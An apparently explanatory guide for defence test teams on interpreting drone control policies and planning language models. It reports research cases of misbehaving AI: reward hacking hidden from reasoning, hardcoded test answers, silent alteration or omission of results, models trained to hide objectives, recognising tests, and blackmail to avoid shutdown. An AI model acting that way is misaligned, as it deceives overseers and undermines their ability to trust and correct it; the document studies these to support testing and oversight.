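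The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends this kind of recording, which it calls "cognitive instrumentation". Developers build in tools that log the system's sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps leading to a decision. The logs can help testers tell whether a problem comes from a coding error, a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor.

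The guidebook also warns that the volume of data may be overwhelming. The volume depends heavily on the network. At four bytes per number and 20 decisions a second, a small policy with 512 activations produces about 150 megabytes an hour, while a network that processes camera images and has five million activations produces about 1.4 terabytes. For the larger network, a team would probably log only some layers, or save the inputs and recompute the activations later.

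### Saliency over time

With the recordings, the tester can make a saliency map for every frame and watch how the highlighted areas change. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines such a sequence with the agent's trajectory and the sources of its reward. People may read an explanation into the sequence without testing it.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a study partly funded by the US Air Force, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) measured how often researchers support claims about game agents with saliency maps alone. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence, making 46 claims between them. Only three of those claims came with any further experimental evidence.

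They then tested three such claims by changing the game instead of the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Maps often highlight a gap in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim for gaps. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting on the gap faded for shifts in one direction and grew for shifts in the other, so it depended on where the gap was.

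In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps highlighted the score on the screen. The researchers froze the displayed score, reset it, made it random or counted it down, and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. The agent's results got worse to differing degrees, usually because it died early, but the highlighting hardly changed. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. A tester could not have used the maps to tell which changes would hurt the agent's performance most.

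The third claim was that the agent monitors nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between one of the five enemies' distance from the agent and its saliency was −0.275, consistent with the claim. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was only −0.028.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it on their own. The landing team can follow up a map by moving things in the simulator. If the policy has a memory, the team should restart from the saved state before each change, because an earlier change could affect later decisions.

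### Breaking the expected reward into parts

A different kind of explanation concerns what the agent expects to gain. Many agents compute a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward they predict from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. A developer can divide the reward into named parts and train the agent to predict each one separately:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*),

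where *c* stands for one part of the reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes showing the parts as bars, so that a person can compare two actions. For the landing drone, ignoring the discount, the values at one moment might be as follows.

| Part of the reward | Descend now | Go around and try again |
|---|---|---|
| Landing on the pad | 80 | 95 |
| Crashing | −10 | −2.5 |
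| Time in the air | −10 | −25 |
| **Total** | **60** | **67.5** |

The agent goes around because doing so lowers the risk of a crash. Going around also improves the chance of landing, which adds 15 points, but the extra time subtracts the same amount. Doubling the time penalty would make descending score higher, at 50 points to 42.5. If commanders would want the drone to go around in both cases, the team has found a weakness in the reward without needing to understand neural networks.

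The developer has to set up reward decomposition before training, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, so the programme should ask for it in the contract. It may reduce performance only slightly. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that agents learned comparably well with and without it in a simulated driving task. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a use of the method in close air combat.

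The bars can mislead if the values don't determine the action. In a common design called actor-critic, an actor chooses the agent's actions and a critic predicts reward to guide the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues showed that the two can learn different things. On 950 CoinRun images, the critic predicted high reward near the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Bars based on this critic would have suggested that the agent would stop at the wall.

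*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) compares a simulated jet's possible actions by their rewards, without looking inside the model. It charts the average reward over 1,000 episodes for the action the agent chose and for the alternatives. In the situations where the agent chose to shoot, shooting earned more than the alternatives under the developer's reward. The comparison does not show which features of the situation led to the choice or whether the reward suited the mission.

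### Probes and what they miss

The tester may want to know whether the landing policy represents the pad's position. She can train a probe to predict that position from the recorded activations, using the simulator's record as the correct answers.

The best-known study of this kind examined AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in its network, which has 20 layers of 16,384 activations each. Some concepts were simple, such as having two bishops, while others, such as king safety, came from the scoring formula of a conventional chess program. For most concepts, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others.

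A probe with thousands of inputs may learn a concept itself instead of detecting it in the network, so the researchers who probed AlphaZero trained two sets of control probes, one on the raw board position and one to predict random numbers. Many concepts were easier to read from the network's activations than from the board, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant to them. The match with human concepts was usually incomplete. The probes also covered only the network, which AlphaZero normally combines with a search through possible moves. Similarly, if a drone combines a learned policy with a conventional route planner, probing the policy alone would not show testers how the planner affects the drone's decisions.

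Probes can find only concepts that somebody has thought to name. In a follow-up study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, checked that another AI agent could learn them, and used them to create chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. Few military programmes could find experts of that calibre for each control policy.

McGrath and colleagues stress that their method shows correlation and not causation. A short example shows why this matters. Suppose activation *a*₁ tracks the direction of the mast, *a*₂ tracks the direction of the pad, and the drone's turn command is

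*u* = 2*a*₁.

Raising *a*₁ by 0.5 changes the command by 1, while raising *a*₂ by 0.5 leaves it unchanged, so the drone steers by the mast. A probe can still read the pad's direction perfectly from *a*₂, which might lead a tester to conclude that the drone steers by the pad. Real networks can carry unused information like this because they pass much of their input from layer to layer, or because another output needs it. To find out whether the policy uses what the probe has read, the tester has to change the activations and watch how the drone responds.

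### Editing the plans of a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) carried out both steps on an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planner, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway.

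The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 activations at that square in one layer and had 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate, as expected if the agent was still working on a plan.

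For the edit, they designed puzzles with a short route and a longer one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the longer one:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*,

where *g* is the set of activations at a square and *w* is the vector. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the longer route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates over 200 puzzles of each type, averaged over five sets of vectors.

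| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors beat the random ones in every case, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on the information the probes read. The random vectors were a necessary control because they also worked about 30% of the time in most cases, and results varied widely from one random vector to the next. Reporting a 56% success rate without this control would have overstated the finding.

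In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further by working out part of the algorithm that a Sokoban network uses. Particular groups of activations store the future moves. The network's weights extend a route forwards from each box and backwards from each target. Where a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can form.

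### From puzzle games to aircraft

A Sokoban agent sees the whole board without error, has four possible moves and faces no opponent. A combat drone has noisy sensors that show only part of the scene, adjusts its controls continuously and may face an enemy who reacts. If it does, its path depends partly on the enemy, so even a perfect reading of the policy's plan would predict the drone's path less well than a Sokoban agent's moves.

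The Sokoban network was also easier to study because its activations form a grid that matches the board, so the researchers knew where to add each vector. A flight policy that takes in speeds, angles and distances may have no such layout. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

A test team can therefore learn little about its own drone from the finding that an agent plans. The procedure is more useful, because a simulator can supply the labels for a probe, such as the drone's position five seconds later, and can replay the same flight with and without an edit. Goal misgeneralisation probably applies to drones more directly, because it requires only that a misleading cue accompany the reward throughout training. This could easily happen when developers build simulated scenes from a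 few templates.

### Evidence from defence programmes

The autonomous systems guidebook states that resources for cognitive instrumentation are currently lacking and that logs may not make AI components understandable. Its section on runtime assurance describes a more established safeguard, a conventional program that monitors the system and takes control if it approaches a safety limit. This lets testers try riskier manoeuvres, but it doesn't explain the policy's decisions. Testers should log every takeover, because the safeguard may have done more than the policy to keep a flight safe.

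Two papers from the Interservice/Industry Training, Simulation and Education Conference (I/ITSEC), a military training conference, propose further ways to examine learned controllers. In *Using AI to Increase Trust in AI*, Russell, Green and colleagues (2023) suggest training a more transparent "observer" model to copy a black-box controller, and then examining the copy. They planned to test this on a network that steers a car from camera images, but they report no results. They also recognise that a copy may make the same decisions for different reasons. For example, a copy of the mast-seeking policy could learn to fly to the pad instead if the mast and pad always appeared together in its training examples.

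*Mapping Trust in AI* (Baugh, Camlic and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a classifier rather than a control policy. The classifier sorted pictures of 480 real airline routes between Atlanta and Orlando and 481 artificial abnormal routes. For each picture, the researchers measured how well its Grad-CAM map agreed with the map of a similar route, then divided this by a measure of the prediction's uncertainty. They converted the result into a trust score and interpreted a score of 0.95 as 95% confidence that the prediction was trustworthy.

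That interpretation is too strong. The score is one minus a p-value, and the p-value is how often chance alone would produce so large a ratio under the method's assumptions. The score is not the probability that a particular prediction is wrong. A classifier that always relied on the same shortcut could also have very consistent maps and score well. The study gives no direct evidence about software that controls an aircraft, and Baugh and colleagues call for tests on more realistic military data.

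DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme took another approach. It aimed to develop systems that can assess how well they will perform a task and tell their human partners. An undated DOT&E web page lists the programme among the research the office follows, but gives no results. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) suggests a difficulty with this approach. In its experiment, an agent playing the game CoinRun could ask a supervisor for help. Asking helped, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state triggered requests only after it had made mistakes. The internal state appeared not to represent the coin at all. A landing policy that doesn't represent the pad may be equally slow to detect that it is heading for the wrong place.

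The most prominent public flights involve the X-62A, a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly while safety pilots on board stand ready to take over. In April 2024, DARPA and the Air Force announced that machine learning agents had flown it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The safety pilots reportedly never had to switch the agents off during the dogfights. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

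These observations of the aircraft and its safety arrangements show that learned policies can control a real fighter in close manoeuvres, which no simulation could establish. Public accounts appear to contain no probe results or activation edits, so they don't show what the agents responded to. An agent might have tracked the opponent's position, or relied on a habit of the opposing pilots that another enemy wouldn't share. Because the software changed so many times, evidence from an early flight may not apply to later versions.

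A test team with the flight recordings could investigate this on the ground. If the recordings include every input and the state of any memory, the team can run them through the exact version of the policy that flew and recompute its activations. The team should first check whether probes trained in the simulator still work on these data, for instance by comparing the probes' estimates of the opponent's position with the opponent's own navigation log. If they don't, the simulator results may not apply to the aircraft in flight.

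## Examining language models used for planning and intelligence

A tester can compare a flight policy's control commands with the path the aircraft took, but a language model produces text, and a fluent paragraph gives few clues about which inputs mattered. Suppose a brigade has to cross a river. Its planning assistant, built on a language model, summarises 40 reports and ranks three courses of action: cross by the north bridge, cross by the south ford, or wait. It ranks the bridge first. The tester wants to know which reports led to that ranking, and whether wording unrelated to the river would have changed it.

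Armed forces already use language models for high-stakes decisions. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, according to the War on the Rocks commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

### Testing the ranking from outside

The tester can begin by removing one report at a time and repeating the request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so she needs several runs of each version. Twenty runs with all 40 reports and 20 with each report missing make 820 runs, or just under seven hours at 30 seconds each. Suppose the model ranks the bridge first in 18 of 20 runs with all the reports, but in only 5 of 20 without report 7, in which army engineers describe the bridge as intact. The ranking appears to depend heavily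 on report 7. She should repeat that comparison with fresh runs, because a few of the 40 comparisons will show large differences by chance. If report 12 also calls the bridge intact, she should also try removing both reports together.

Randomness also affects the wording test. If the model ranks the bridge first in 90% of runs and the ford first in the rest, two runs of the same request will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The tester can attribute a difference to a typing error only if the top choice changes in clearly more than 18% of pairs of requests with and without the error.

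*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) lists other conditions to vary when a model answers from a fixed collection of documents. They include jargon, negation, false assumptions in the question, and "distractor" documents that are obsolete or come from another context. Some questions should have no answer in the documents, so that the right response is "I don't know". A tester can also follow a correct answer with "Are you sure?" and see whether the model changes its answer.

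Documents also differ in date and authority. Suppose the engineers' report is a day old, and a press article from this morning claims that the bridge has collapsed. The tester can run four versions of the test, swapping the dates, the source labels, both or neither, to find out whether the assistant follows the newer document or the more official one.

These tests cover much of what a commander would ask about one ranking. Internal methods help when the tester wants to trace how the model used a report, doesn't know which cue to vary, or suspects that the model behaves differently during testing.

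### Activation patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them, and each layer reads the list and adds to its values. Parts of each layer called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model turns the last token's final list into a score for every possible next token, and a higher score makes a token more likely.

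Activation patching tests whether a chosen set of activations carries the information that changed an answer. It takes four steps:

1. Write two requests that differ in one fact. In one, report 7 calls the north bridge "intact", and in the other it calls the bridge "ruined". The two words should take up the same number of tokens so that everything after them lines up.
2. Run the "intact" request and save the activations.
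3. For both requests, record the score for "North" minus the score for "South" at the point where the model names its first choice.
4. Run the "ruined" request again, overwrite one set of activations with the saved ones, let the remaining layers finish, and record the difference again.

The share of the original difference that the patch restores is

*R* = (*d*_patched − *d*_ruined) / (*d*_intact − *d*_ruined).

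Suppose the difference is 3.0 for the "intact" request and −1.0 for the "ruined" one. A difference of *d* makes "North" (the bridge) e^*d* times as likely as "South" (the ford), so the bridge is about 20 times as likely as the ford for the "intact" request and about a third as likely for the "ruined" one.

| Activations copied into the "ruined" run | North minus South | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
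| None | −1.0 | 0% |
| Layer 10, at the word "ruined" | 2.6 | 90% |
| Layer 50, at the word "ruined" | −0.6 | 10% |
| Layer 50, at the engineers' signature | −0.9 | 2.5% |
| Layer 50, at the last token | 2.2 | 80% |

By layer 50, most of the information about the bridge has moved from report 7 to the last token, where the model makes its choice. The shares add up to more than 100% because the patches at layer 10 and at the last token affect the same information at different points in the model's computation.

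The model may take account of who wrote the report even though the figure for the signature is small. Both requests carry the same signature, so patching can't reveal its effect. To test that, the tester needs another pair of requests that differ only in the signature. A large share shows that the copied activations are enough to change the answer, but the model may have another route to the same answer, perhaps through report 12. She can check by copying activations from the "ruined" run into the "intact" run and seeing whether the preference for the bridge disappears.

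In the Sokoban experiment, researchers added a probe's vector to the network's activations. Patching doesn't need a probe, because it replaces activations from one run with activations from another run of the same model. But mixing two runs can still put the network into a state that no real request would produce.

Patching every token at every layer takes too long. With 80 layers and 8,000 tokens, the tester would need 640,000 patches, which would take about two weeks at two seconds each. If she instead copies all the tokens of one report across ten layers at a time, she needs 320 runs, which take 11 minutes. She can then look more closely at the few blocks that affect the output.

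### Sparse autoencoders

Patching finds where information is, but the tester still has to guess what else those activations represent. Single activations rarely have a clear meaning, because a network can spread each concept over many of them and so store more concepts than it has activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It converts a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of features *f*, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

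*f* = max(0, *Ax* + *b*), *x̂* = *Bf* + *c*.

Training adjusts *A*, *B*, *b* and *c* to make this quantity small:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ *f*.

The left-hand term penalises inaccurate reconstruction of the activations, and the right-hand term penalises using many features at once. A list of 8,000 activations might become 100,000 features, of which fewer than 100 are above zero for any one token. A person, or more often another language model, labels each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

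At report 7, the tester might find features labelled "damaged infrastructure" and "military engineers". She can set one to zero, rebuild the activations and see whether the ranking changes. The rebuilt activations are never exact, so she should compare the result with a run that uses unedited rebuilt activations. The label can also be wrong, since it is based only on the passages someone looked at.

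Sparse autoencoders have had disappointing results on practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on sparse features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than ordinary probes of the activations, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data. The team gave this line of research a lower priority. A tester who already knows what concept to look for should therefore try a probe first. The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, and audits of models with planted behaviours test whether they help in that situation.

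### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the route from the words of one request to one output token. To make one, researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable network built from sparse features. They run the request and calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the output score. If a "ruined bridge" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "route blocked" feature, it adds 2.0 to that feature. Software deletes weak connections, and researchers group features with similar meanings. Finally, they suppress a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

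The graph shows whatever the replacement network fails to reproduce as unexplained error. The standard calculation also takes as given which parts of the text the attention heads attend to. The graph may therefore show how the statement about the bridge affected the ranking, but not why the model used report 7 and not a report that contradicted it. This is a serious gap for a tester who is mainly concerned with sources.

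Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs showed only part of the model's computation, and Anthropic said people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. The brigade's request is far longer. A team could cut it to two conflicting sentences, but would then have to show with patching that the model treats the full request the same way.

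### Audits for planted behaviours

A supplier's model might also have a tendency that nobody suspects, such as favouring one country in its advice. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem in 2025 by training a model to exploit supposed biases in the software that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams that didn't know this objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

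The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Four teams are too few to support firm conclusions, and the experiment can't show how much the weights and the data each contributed. The data may have helped a great deal, because the training documents described the biases in plain language.

AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including agreeing with users who are wrong and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, producing 56 models in all. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation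 succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the tester forces the opening words of the reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering: a vector added to the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

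The three best tools don't read activations. They did better than ordinary chat only when another language model generated many varied prompts for them.

Tools that used activations gave mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On the hardest type, which was trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

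The averages hide some successes. One set of models argued against AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. For the version that was easiest to audit, chat alone exposed this behavior in 1 of 16 attempts, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8. But varied prompts for prefilling or text completion exposed it in 15, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, exposed it in 14.

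Part of the problem was the investigator, Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. One model under investigation had learned to pass impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator or an experienced person might have made better use of the same evidence.

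The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. False alarms are a real risk, since models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have. A military team should add models without planted behaviours to the test set, as in the calibration procedure for saliency tools. As with planted shortcuts, planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually during training.

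Despite these results, evaluators may still need access to a model's weights. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Reading words from the middle of the network

A newer tool lists words that the model is inclined to say but may never write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces this tool, the Jacobian lens. The researchers take the activations *h* at one layer and measure, with gradients, how a small change there would alter the final layer at the same token and every later one. They average this over 1,000 texts to get a matrix *J* for the layer. For a new request, the lens gives

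softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*)),

where *W* is the model's own conversion from final activations to token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tester reads the top few words. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation generally leads the model to say, and not just its effect in one text.

The title refers to a theory in neuroscience in which many brain processes read from a small shared store of information. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations they find with their lens play a similar role, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. A tester can use the lens without accepting the comparison.

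Some of the examples are close to intelligence work. In one audit, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and left them out of its answer without telling the user. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model processed those results. A commander would want to know if a planning assistant had discarded a report in this way. In another audit, Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't disclose the change. In that case, the lens showed "hiding" and "secret".

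Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model from the 2025 auditing experiment. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 in the middle layers on all three kinds of prompt they tried, one of which included simple questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a model without the planted objective. The logit lens, an older tool that applies *W* directly to the middle layers, detected neither word in the model with the planted objective.

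This is promising, but the researchers knew which two words to count. Most of the other words in the lists were ordinary, such as "assistant" and "chat", and a tester without that knowledge might have passed over "reward". A word can also appear on a list for several reasons. In a different model, trained to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "trick" appeared as soon as it had trained on documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating, so they may partly reflect the content of those documents.

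An empty list proves little, because the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and may miss behaviour so practised that it bypasses these representations.

The lens also allows narrower patching. If the activations contain 3.0 units in the direction for "north" and 0.5 in the direction for "south", the tester can swap the two amounts, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the ranking reverses. Teams can practise on public models, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a public model.

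### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The same network generates the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning can omit whatever changed the answer, so it is not a reliable log of the decision. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a related experiment, models learned to exploit faulty scoring in six training environments and did so in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

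Newer models may do better or worse, so the team should measure how often its own system discloses an influence. Suppose the team adds the sentence "The commander favours the ford" to 200 requests, and the top choice switches from the bridge to the ford in 60. The reasoning mentions the commander's preference in 21 of those 60, or 35%. However, some switches would have happened without the added sentence. If the assistant normally ranks the bridge first 90% of the time, chance alone would produce about 200 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 of them. If all 21 mentions fall among the other 42 switches, the rate is 50%. The assistant therefore discloses the influence roughly 35% to 50% of the time, before allowing for sampling error.

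Developers still consider written reasoning worth reading. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations described it as a useful but fragile means of oversight that changes in training could destroy. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that software monitoring a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour better than software that saw only its actions and final answers. Both groups were discussing the reasoning itself, but some vendors show customers only a summary, which may omit more than the reasoning does.

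A model's written reasoning is most useful to a tester as a source of leads. If it mentions a particular report, she can remove that report from the input and see whether the model's answer changes. When the reasoning leaves a report out, she still knows very little about whether that report affected the answer.

### When the model recognises a test

A behavioural test shows how a model would act in use only if the model does not treat an obvious test differently. Gurnee and colleagues examined this with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, using an invented scenario in which the model has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. In 71% of runs, the model stated in its written reasoning that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail.

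The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario. The researchers then removed the directions for these and similar words from the activations and repeated the runs.

| | Unaltered model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that it is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the runs were independent, finding no blackmail in 180 runs would put the rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. A team with only that result would not have known that the altered model blackmailed in about 7% of runs. The altered model still refused in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

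The 7% figure may not be the rate in real use either. Suppose the unaltered model never attempts blackmail when it recognises a test and attempts it 7% of the time otherwise. If it recognised the test only in the 71% of runs where its output said so, we would expect about 180 × 0.29 × 0.07 ≈ 4 attempts, but there were none. Chance could explain the gap. The model may also have recognised some tests without writing so, or removing the directions may have affected more than recognition. A team repeating the experiment should also remove random directions of similar size, the kind of control that proved necessary in the Sokoban study.

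Military test material is often easy to recognise because it contains invented countries, exercise names and unusually tidy reports. A team with access to the activations can run the lens on its test requests and on genuine requests from an archive, then count how often words such as "fictional" and "fake" appear in each set of results. The genuine requests provide a baseline, since planners use words such as "scenario" and "simulation" in real work. If the counts are much higher for the test requests, the team can rewrite them with real place names and ordinary clutter and repeat the behavioural test. Similar counts would make the test more credible, though the model might still recognise it in a way that the lens doesn't capture.

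### When the vendor keeps the weights

Patching, sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens all require access to a model's weights, which defence users often don't have. In August, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon had added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini. The developers of all three keep the weights of their leading models private.

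With only a chat window, the team can still remove reports, change wording, add hints and measure how often the reasoning mentions them. Prefilling requires permission to write the start of the reply, and text completion and user sampling require a way around the normal chat format. If the vendor provides token scores and the model answers directly, one query gives the exact difference between the scores for "North" and "South", so the removal test takes 41 queries instead of 820 runs. If the model reasons first, the scores depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so the tester still needs repeated runs.

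When a question can be answered only by examining the model's activations, the vendor's engineers could run the tests. The team would supply pairs of requests and write down in advance what each result would mean. It should include some unmarked pairs with no meaningful difference, to check whether the vendor reports effects that aren't there. This evidence is still weaker than evidence the government gathers itself, because the vendor controls the model, the tools and the account of what happened.

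New American contract rules may help test teams obtain documents about a language model, though not its activations. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes guidance from October 2026 that applies the Trump administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" to language models. Depending on the system's use and risk, officials may ask vendors about training, evaluations, safeguards and other controls on the output. Vendors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an output that appears to break the principles. A team could use these provisions to learn about hidden instructions or filters that affect a ranking.

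The Pentagon's guidance on language models may not cover the national security systems that matter most here. The White House memorandum behind it does not apply to those systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. It is unclear from press accounts how the Pentagon's version treats them, so a team testing an intelligence tool should ask its contracting office.

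### Published defence guidance on generative AI

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing excludes generative AI. The department's 2025 guidebook for developmental testing describes the field as "still in its infancy" and leaves a fuller treatment to a later edition. It does note that people use these models, unlike vehicle detectors, for tasks the developers never trained them to do, so testers may have to find out which other tasks a model can do reliably. If the brigade bought its assistant to summarise reports and the staff began using it to rank plans, a test of the summaries would not cover the new use. As of May 2026, the developmental test office had no formally approved policy on AI of any kind.

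The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), written for the department, concludes that a reusable testing setup for generative AI needs further study of metrics and datasets. It also needs a way to balance results on tasks whose goals conflict, such as giving a complete summary and a short one.

The department's AI office has been more active, mostly in measuring outputs. In February 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) reported a one-year contract with Scale AI to build a test framework, including evaluation sets for tasks such as organising the findings of after-action reports. The office later ran a trial in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models for military medicine (Fox, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*). It also released a public toolkit for managing the risks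 of generative AI (CDAO, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024).

The time available for testing has shrunk. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires leading models to be adopted within 30 days of release, and a new board can waive testing requirements that are not set by law, according to War on the Rocks. Thirty days is enough for the removal and wording tests, and for patching on a few important questions if the team has the model's weights. Sparse autoencoders and the replacement networks behind attribution graphs are harder to fit in because each describes one model's activations, so researchers have to train new ones for each new model. The Jacobian lens is quicker to rebuild because it needs only gradients from about a thousand texts.

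## Confirming a suspected weakness in operational trials

After analysing a model on a computer, a test team may strongly suspect what drives the model's output but not know whether this matters in the field, where drones shake, light changes and crews hide their vehicles. To find out, the team has to turn its suspicion into a prediction specific enough for a trial to disprove.

### From a saliency map to a prediction

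Suppose the team makes saliency maps for the vehicle detector, and in many images the highlighted area lies on the road. The maps suggest that the detector relies on the road but don't confirm it, so the team runs the road-for-grass test on its 450 exercise images of vehicles on roads. The detector finds 405 of the 450 vehicles before the edit and 315 (70%) after it. When the team instead edits an equally large patch of open ground, the detector finds 398, so traces of the editing explain little of the drop. Because 315 is below the limit of 334 that the team set in advance, the team plans its next trial over fields and tree lines.

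The Department of Defense guidebook on AI describes this kind of check as metamorphic testing. Testers often don't know the correct output for a new input, but they may know how a particular change to the input should affect the output. Replacing the road with grass should not change the answer "vehicle", but deleting the vehicle should.

The team next uses simulation to vary conditions that are fixed in the stored images, rendering the same vehicle at several distances from a road. Suppose the detector finds 90% of vehicles on the road, 85% at 10 metres away and 70% at 50 metres, where the road is no longer in the picture. This decline would fit the suspicion and help the team choose where to park the vehicles in the trial.

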